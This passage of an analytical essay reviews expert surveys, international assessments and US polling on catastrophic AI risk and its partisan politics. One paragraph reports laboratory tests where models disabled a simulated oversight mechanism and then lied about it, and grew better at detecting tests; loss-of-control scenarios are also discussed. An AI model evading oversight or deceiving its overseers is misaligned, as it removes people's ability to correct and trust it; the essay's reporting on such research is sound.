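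The Delphi researchers also acknowledge that the specialists in AI risk they chose may be worse at estimating probabilities than forecasters with a good record, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Wording affected the ratings for the welfare of AI systems so badly that the team left that risk out of its charts. The study is better suited to comparing how specialists rate different risks than to estimating how many AI researchers fear a catastrophe.

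### Why experts disagree

Severin Field, a researcher on a Cambridge AI safety fellowship, looked for the beliefs that lead experts to give different estimates of existential risk from AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements and their familiarity with eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety.

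The respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group expected advanced AI to act more like an agent and to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Across the whole sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a danger deserves serious work and that the people who talk about it most exaggerate it.

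Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. In Field's detailed results, 63 per cent had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (His abstract gives an incompatible figure.) Field concludes that efforts to persuade experts should start by explaining the basic concepts.

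That conclusion assumes that learning the concepts makes people worry, but worry may instead lead people to learn the concepts. A researcher who already fears a catastrophe has a reason to read about it, and one who finds the first few papers unconvincing will probably stop. Familiarity with the terms also partly reflects which community a person belongs to. "Coherent extrapolated volition", another term on the list, refers to a proposal for having an AI act on what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction, and few people outside his circle have had reason to use it.

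The sample makes this hard to sort out. It included very few safety researchers, most of them from Field's own fellowship. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 out of 5 and academics 2.9. A gap that wide is probably real, but it may reflect who joins a safety fellowship as much as what people learn there. Field also found that the safety researchers knew slightly less about some standard machine learning methods, so each group could argue that the other lacked relevant knowledge.

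An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would teach the concepts to a random half of a group of AI experts, teach the other half something unrelated, and compare the two halves' estimates some months later.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 commissioned a shared review of the evidence. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. Bengio chairs the project, more than 30 people write the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides much of the staff support. The contributors hold a wide range of views. Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan and Hinton are senior advisers. The report does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor.

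Outside specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior scientists, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers consider all the comments and have "full discretion" over the text.

Companies can therefore comment on the report but cannot veto its contents. Eighteen businesses reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nasscom, the trade association of India's software industry, is listed among the civil society reviewers. The industry probably has more influence through the evidence, because the tests that laboratories publish shape the literature available to summarise. The report marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and these include several of the main experiments on loss of control.

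Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that are capable enough and tend to use their capabilities harmfully, and people who deploy them where they can do damage. In February they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at the level needed. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Models had also become better at recognising when someone was testing them.

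Parts of the 2026 International AI Safety Report quickly became outdated. The report used evidence published before December 2025, when agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and it described long autonomous operation as not yet feasible. Agents now often finish tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The July break-in at Hugging Face would still fall outside the report's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control at a tolerable cost. Officials and journalists who call it a loss of control are using the phrase more loosely.

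The writers describe both sides of the disagreement and give references for each. Some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The writers trace much of the dispute to different expectations about what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. They do not estimate how many experts hold each view or how likely loss of control is.

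### The comparison with the climate panel

Scientists write the long reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but delegates from its member governments must approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists attend and can object to wording that the evidence does not support. The summaries use a fixed vocabulary in which "likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

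This procedure makes a summary hard for governments to disown, since their own delegates accepted every sentence. It also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014, delegates cut a summary's charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income.

The AI report avoids that kind of bargaining, but no government has committed itself to its findings. The list of places that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. Officials in the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are, can therefore treat the report as somebody else's opinion.

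### The United Nations panel

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The 40 members, two of them from the United States, were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Some, as Minkara notes, come from the private sector, including Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. The panel's funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the founder of eBay set up.

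In July the panel published the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which its members prepared in about three months. Governments did not approve the text. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The panel warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

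The panel's mandate includes recording disagreements among scientists, but it does this better for economics than for catastrophic risks. It reports that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ by a factor of ten. It warns about loss of control but leaves out the opposing view that Bengio and colleagues set out. Its list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions includes jobs and the misuse of biology, but not loss of control. A fuller report is due in 2027.

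The panel and the International AI Safety Report are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the panel and chairs the report, two more panel members are senior advisers to the report, and the panel cites the report on several central points. An official who treats them as two separate confirmations is therefore double-counting.

Scientists agree more readily about what to study than about how large the risk is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists, among its priorities, ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. A person who thinks this risk is tiny can support that research in the hope of being proved right.

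### Whether agreement persuades the public

Most people cannot judge the evidence on AI or the climate for themselves, so they may rely on what they believe experts think. In 2015 the psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed that perceived agreement among experts is a gateway to people's own beliefs. In their model, a consensus message, such as "97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change", first corrects people's estimate of how many experts agree. The new estimate then changes their own beliefs and level of worry, which in turn raise support for action.

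*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues, is the largest international test of the idea. The researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to read either a consensus message or an unrelated text. The message improved estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move the average reader past about 68 per cent of the comparison group. Belief in climate change rose by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move the average reader past 52 to 54 per cent. The effect on worry was about as small and might have been zero, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

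The evidence supported the first step of the theory well but the later steps only weakly. The misleading climate petition described earlier produced a similar pattern in reverse.

Applying this to AI raises a problem that climate researchers did not have. Nearly all of them agreed on the fact they were communicating, that people are warming the planet. AI experts largely agree that the risk deserves attention, but their estimates of its probability range from almost zero to near certainty. An average hides this disagreement. If 100 experts all put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, the average is the same as if 90 of them said 1 per cent and the other ten said 91. All 100 might agree in either case that governments should pay attention, but only in the first do they agree on how likely catastrophe is.

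A message such as "77 per cent of AI experts say researchers should be concerned" would accurately reflect Field's survey, but many readers would probably take it to mean that most experts expect a catastrophe. Telling them that the median estimate is 5 per cent would be more precise, but it could reassure people who had feared worse.

Consensus messages work best on people who underestimate how much experts agree, but the public may already have a fairly accurate view of expert opinion. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

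People can agree that AI extinction risk should be a priority without agreeing on how likely it is, as a survey at Harvard shows. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk there on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. They polled the audience before and after, and 89 of about 180 people answered both times. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority, but 43 per cent put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment below 40 per cent.

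| Who answered | Number | Agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a global priority |
|---|---|---|
| American voters, July 2023 | 1,001 | 70 per cent |
| Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | 273 | About 40 per cent |
| Audience at the Harvard event, before | 89 | 93 per cent |
| The same audience, after | 89 | 96 per cent |

The undergraduates and the audience answered the same question at the same university, and the audience was more than twice as likely to agree. Two years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from the kind of people who choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title.

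After the event, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares also found no significant link between how much people had previously heard about the subject and how worried they were when they arrived. This seems at odds with Field's finding, though such a link would be hard to detect in an audience where nearly everybody was worried. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two authors was the speaker. It also tested an hour of argument rather than a message about what experts think, so at most it suggests that newcomers are the easiest to persuade.

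### Objections and replies

Critics of the industry can object that some of the best-known signatories have a stake in what they sign. The three company heads who signed the extinction statement were building the technology it concerned, and every signer of the July letter worked for a company building it. This is a fair reason to doubt that the July letter shows independent opinion. The objection is weaker against the 2023 statement, which many academics also signed, and weaker still against the two assessments, because companies could not decide their text. But academics have interests too. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is developing AI without goals of its own, and the report he chairs mentions such systems as a promising line of research. His affiliation is printed next to his name, so readers can take it into account.

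Critics also complain that agreement among many people tends to produce bland wording, since nobody on a panel of 40 can insist on a sharp sentence that ten others dislike. In climate science this seems to have led to understatement more often than to alarm. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama". Defenders of joint assessments can reply that a bland sentence is informative if people who disagree about everything else accept it. Bengio and colleagues partly avoided the problem by printing both views of extinction instead of a compromise, but this gives little help to an official who wants to know which view is better supported.

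The most serious objection is that people claim more agreement than the documents contain. In *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, Shein (2026) reported that the UN panel had found nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel wrote only that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions. Bengio made the broader claim in a United Nations (2026) press release. It is probably true, but the lack of a guarantee does not show how likely the harm is. In the same release, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, used the report to urge leaders to act "without delay", although the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it.

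Supporters of these efforts can answer that journalists and politicians simplify every scientific report, and that officials who wait for experts to agree on a probability may not act until after a catastrophe. That is a good argument for acting under uncertainty, but it doesn't justify describing the uncertainty as a consensus. Doing so is also risky, because if the public comes to believe experts agree that catastrophe is likely, anyone who wants to discredit the whole subject need only cite a few of the many distinguished researchers who disagree.

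## Party politics and public opinion on AI risk

Warnings about AI would be easier to discredit if the subject divided Americans by party, as climate change does. In 2000, Democrats were 14 percentage points more likely than Republicans to tell Gallup pollsters that they worried a great deal about climate change. By 2017 the gap had reached 49 points, although the scientific evidence had become stronger, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. Americans are less divided over AI, but some polls suggest that they are starting to split by party on it too.

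### How party cues divided opinion on climate change

A party cue is a signal from a political leader or party that tells supporters what position to take. When leaders take sides on an unfamiliar subject, news organisations report the dispute, partly because journalists find conflict newsworthy. Supporters who know little about the subject then adopt the view of a leader they trust, and some supporters of the other party move the opposite way because they dislike that leader. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes cues as a shortcut that saves people effort but is often unreliable.

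*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Democratic leaders added to Republican doubt about climate change by endorsing the science. A popular account blames oil companies and the sceptics they funded. Merkley and Stecula tracked climate scepticism across nearly 200 opinion polls and used software to measure how often politicians' messages appeared in the news. Republicans' scepticism was closely associated with the volume of messages from Democrats, at least 90 per cent of which had supported climate science or climate policy since the 1990s. Republican leaders were less consistent, and under 20 per cent of their messages cast doubt on the science while George W. Bush was president.

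The best-known messenger was Al Gore, a former Democratic vice president whose documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006. The next year he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News. About three-quarters of Republicans viewed him unfavourably at the time. Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, in which Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science reported more doubt about it.

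Unlike the experiment, the news coverage did not isolate the effect of the messenger. Fox began running stories in 2007 that portrayed climate change as a hoax by scientists and liberal politicians, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *Competing Media Stories and U.S. Public Opinion on Climate Change*. A Republican who saw Gore on Fox may have been watching an attack on him, so the polls cannot show whether Gore or the attack had more effect.

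Merkley and Stecula also concede that the industry's campaign may have influenced Republican politicians. By Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 per cent of Republican messages opposed climate science or policy. An oil company that persuades a senator may not need to reach the senator's voters, so the evidence on party cues does not rule out industry influence.

Cues from politicians influence opinion more on some subjects than on others. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical of climate change than other conservatives, but no more sceptical of evolution. People probably hold beliefs about evolution that politicians did not give them and cannot easily change. Few people had firm opinions about AI before 2023, which makes AI more like climate change than evolution.

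### From equal concern to a party gap

Republicans were initially the more worried party. In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, 70 per cent of Donald Trump's 2020 voters and 60 per cent of Joe Biden's thought AI threatened humanity, according to Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*.

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats were more concerned. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, the figures were 50 and 51 per cent, according to its *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). The parties converged because concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats. The national figure does not reflect these shifts,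 as it was 52 per cent in both 2023 and June 2026, according to Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

Trust in the government to regulate AI changed more sharply. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, it was 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Trump replaced Biden between the two polls, so many people were probably judging the president rather than anything to do with AI.

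Opinions of AI companies also diverged, which a change of president explains less easily. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans distrusted the companies equally, but by 2026 the share with little or no confidence in them was 12 points higher among Democrats. In May, The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar pattern in the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, had a gap of only one point in 2026. It had not been in the poll before, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

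Republicans may already have stopped moving towards the industry. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026, though they remained the most trusting group.

### Real change and differences in wording

In 2026 polls about AI, the gap between Democrats and Republicans ranged from one percentage point to about 25. Nearly everyone in both parties saw some risk to society in a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) poll, but Democrats were much more likely to call the risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens, majorities in both parties thought the government had done too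 little to regulate AI. The parties were fairly close on whether AI is developing too fast in YouGov's May poll, *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), but much further apart in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll in 2026 | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans |
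|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| YouGov, May | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison, July | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

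Much of the variation in the partisan gap across polls comes from how strong an opinion each question requires. If a question asks only whether people see some risk, a mildly worried Republican and a very worried Democrat give the same answer, so the parties look alike.

The two polls on speed are easier to compare because people in both could answer that AI was moving too fast, about right or too slowly. If the change between them is real, it came almost entirely from Republicans in the months when Trump came out against a slowdown, as one would expect if they were following him. But different organisations ran the polls, and the age patterns also differ. Older people were the most likely to say "too fast" in May, while in October people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Differences in how the pollsters found or questioned people could therefore explain some of the party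 gap too.

The gap could also widen without anyone changing their mind about AI, if worried Republicans stopped calling themselves Republicans, but this can explain only a little of the change. Suppose 68 of 100 Republicans say AI is moving too fast. For that share to fall to half through departures alone, 36 people would have to leave the party, all of them from the worried 68. The party lost many voters in 2026, but far fewer than a third of its supporters.

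Wording matters even more when pollsters ask about extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters said in May and June that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In mid-September, 63 per cent of 2,064 adults told Politico's pollster that there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten might disagree with the first statement and agree with the other two.

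Quinnipiac's figure is much higher than the 54 per cent it found in May 2023 (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 2023), but the 2023 question made people choose between AI threatening humanity and helping it, so some who expected both would have chosen "help". Reuters/Ipsos has found that 62 per cent of voters see a risk to humankind's future, almost the same as the 61 per cent of adults who said in May 2023 that AI could threaten civilisation. Those questions also differ, so the similar figures do not show that opinion stayed the same.

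Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that about three-quarters of each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Fear of extinction was therefore widespread long before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the laboratory leaders' calls for a slowdown. Those events may have increased it, but none of these polls can show by how much.

Gallup has repeatedly asked Americans about general harm from AI. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, back to its 2023 level. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 30 per cent in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2026.

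### Where the parties agree and where they part

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm.

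The gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI's environmental effects has grown quickly. It was 13 points in 2025, according to *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, a report from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. By September 2026, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Americans already disagreed by party about the environment, and that division may be extending to AI as people learn how much power and water data centres use.

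Party has long affected views of AI policy more than views of the danger. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms, but Democrats supported more regulation. Republican support for regulating AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent between the two surveys, as ChatGPT came out.

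Democrats and Republicans also trust different regulators. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only a third of Republicans did. Republicans who believe AI is dangerous may still oppose a law that resembles European regulation.

Voters have not yet decided which party is better on AI. In July 2026, 51 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on it. But most people answer along party lines once a question names a president. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. AI regulation divided the parties least, yet 73 per cent of Democrats and only 8 per cent of Republicans thought she would have handled it better.

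### Trump's position and the factions in both parties

Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks it would help China. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, suggests that his position had only partly reached his supporters. Among Republicans, 77 per cent approved of his performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy and 42 per cent were unsure about it. When asked for their own priority, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 18 per cent chose innovation. More than a quarter of them believed that Trump also put safety first, so they may have thought they agreed with him. The published results do not name a sponsor, so they call for some caution.

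Politico's September poll asked more directly about slowing down. Overall, 48 per cent of respondents favoured a pause in AI development and 31 per cent wanted it to continue. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), Harris voters supported a pause by 58 to 28 per cent, and Trump voters by 44 to 40. The two groups were equally likely, at 17 per cent, to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether a slowdown was acceptable if it meant falling behind other countries, as Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reported. The Republican argument about China therefore works by raising the price of caution, and people can accept it without doubting the danger. (Politico's pollster, a London firm called Public First, is not the American super PAC network of that name.)

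Few Trump voters want AI left to the market either. In Politico's *Poll* (2026) from May, only 13 per cent of them said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI. About three-quarters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies, but that figure includes both people who would support binding tests and people who might be satisfied with a voluntary accord.

Republican leaders openly disagree about AI regulation. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, headlined a September 2026 event called the Pro-Human Assembly with Bernie Sanders. In 2025, Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to make developers of advanced AI take part in a federal testing programme. The same month that bill was introduced, Ted Cruz proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. David Sacks, who opposes Amodei's plan for a regulator,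 is closer to Cruz's position. Hawley and Bannon distrust large technology companies and fear for workers' jobs, while Sacks and Cruz worry more that regulation would let China take the lead.

Democrats are also divided. Sanders, an independent who sits with them in the Senate, wants to ban the development of superintelligence, and many of the party's candidates campaigned against data centres in 2026. Others have been friendlier to the industry. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida won re-election after Leading the Future spent more than $300,000 supporting him in the primaries. Governors Newsom and Hochul both resisted the strictest bills their legislatures passed.

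These quarrels probably slow partisan sorting, because a Republican who hears both Bannon and Trump gets no single cue to follow. They also let people who want regulation use messengers from both parties. If Gore did repel Republicans, a campaign led only by Sanders might repel them too, and including Bannon would reduce that risk.

### What the November election measured

In exit polls from November 2026, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed having one in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Most people who opposed one backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted mainly for Republicans, so party loyalty outweighed the issue for them.

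Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August poll of 1,000 adults in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed local data centres. Opponents intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race by 48 to 25 per cent, and a link between opposition and voting intention remained after controlling for party, ideology and demographic traits. Some opponents may have turned against data centres because a candidate they already liked did, and one survey cannot distinguish this from opposition influencing their vote.

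The economy explains the result better. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump, in which voters who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats and most voters disapproved of his tariffs and the war in Iran. Data centres may have added to economic complaints by raising electricity bills, but voters reacting to their bills would be voting on prices more than on AI.

Few people oppose data centres because they fear a catastrophe. When respondents to the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI or its makers, which could include fear of catastrophe among many other concerns. A vote to stop a data centre is therefore poor evidence that the voter wants frontier models tested.

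Pollsters can distinguish between fears about AI by asking about each one. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. Many people who fear a catastrophe may therefore be thinking of misuse, and might not support rules meant to prevent loss of control. In a Gallup poll, 79 per cent said AI would reduce the number of US jobs within ten years.

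It is harder to tell which fear affects how people vote. Only 6 per cent of voters in Jain's poll ranked AI among their two most important issues, and even among those who thought extinction likely, fewer than one in ten did. A person can also have several fears at once. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the film *Terminator*. A politician could seek his vote by promising to protect drivers, without mentioning control of AI.

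### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 42 per cent felt both equally. In the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, about half were more concerned than excited, among the highest shares. These countries have very different party systems, so American politics cannot be the only source of the worry.

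Trust in regulators varies between countries. A KPMG study that Axios cited in 2023 found that 45 per cent of people in Britain and 49 per cent in the United States were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 70 per cent in India and 86 per cent in China. People in China may be less free to criticise their government to a pollster.

There is little evidence on whether opinion about catastrophic AI risk is dividing by party outside the United States. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of AI content moderation, predicted that supporters of Germany's Green Party would favour it but did not predict consistent differences among the other parties' supporters, because German parties disagree less about digital policy. This may not apply to opinion about catastrophic risk.

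### Who gains, and whether the industry caused it

If views on AI risk divided along party lines, companies that want to block federal regulation would benefit, because 41 senators opposing it out of party loyalty could stop most bills, whatever most voters wanted. Companies that ask for a federal law, such as Anthropic, would be worse off because they need votes from both parties.

An industry that depends on one party is exposed when that party loses. After the November election, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas. That risk may be one reason Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties, although its main donors gave most of their political money to Republicans. If the August survey is right, Democrats gained votes from anger at data centres, which gives them more reason than Republican strategists to keep the issue partisan. One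 Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was most needed.

The industry's advertising probably did not cause the partisan sorting so far. Most of its election ads did not mention AI, and the party gap in trust had opened by February 2026, before most of them ran. The timing better fits the change of president.

Industry money could instead have influenced voters through party leaders, as oil money may have done on climate change. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $116 million in the 2026 elections, mainly to Republicans, and Sacks came to the White House from venture capital. Donors and advisers might have persuaded Trump to oppose regulation, and Republican voters might then have followed him. There is no good evidence of what Trump would have done without them. He had his own reasons to favour fast development,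 including competition with China and the industry's contribution to economic growth.
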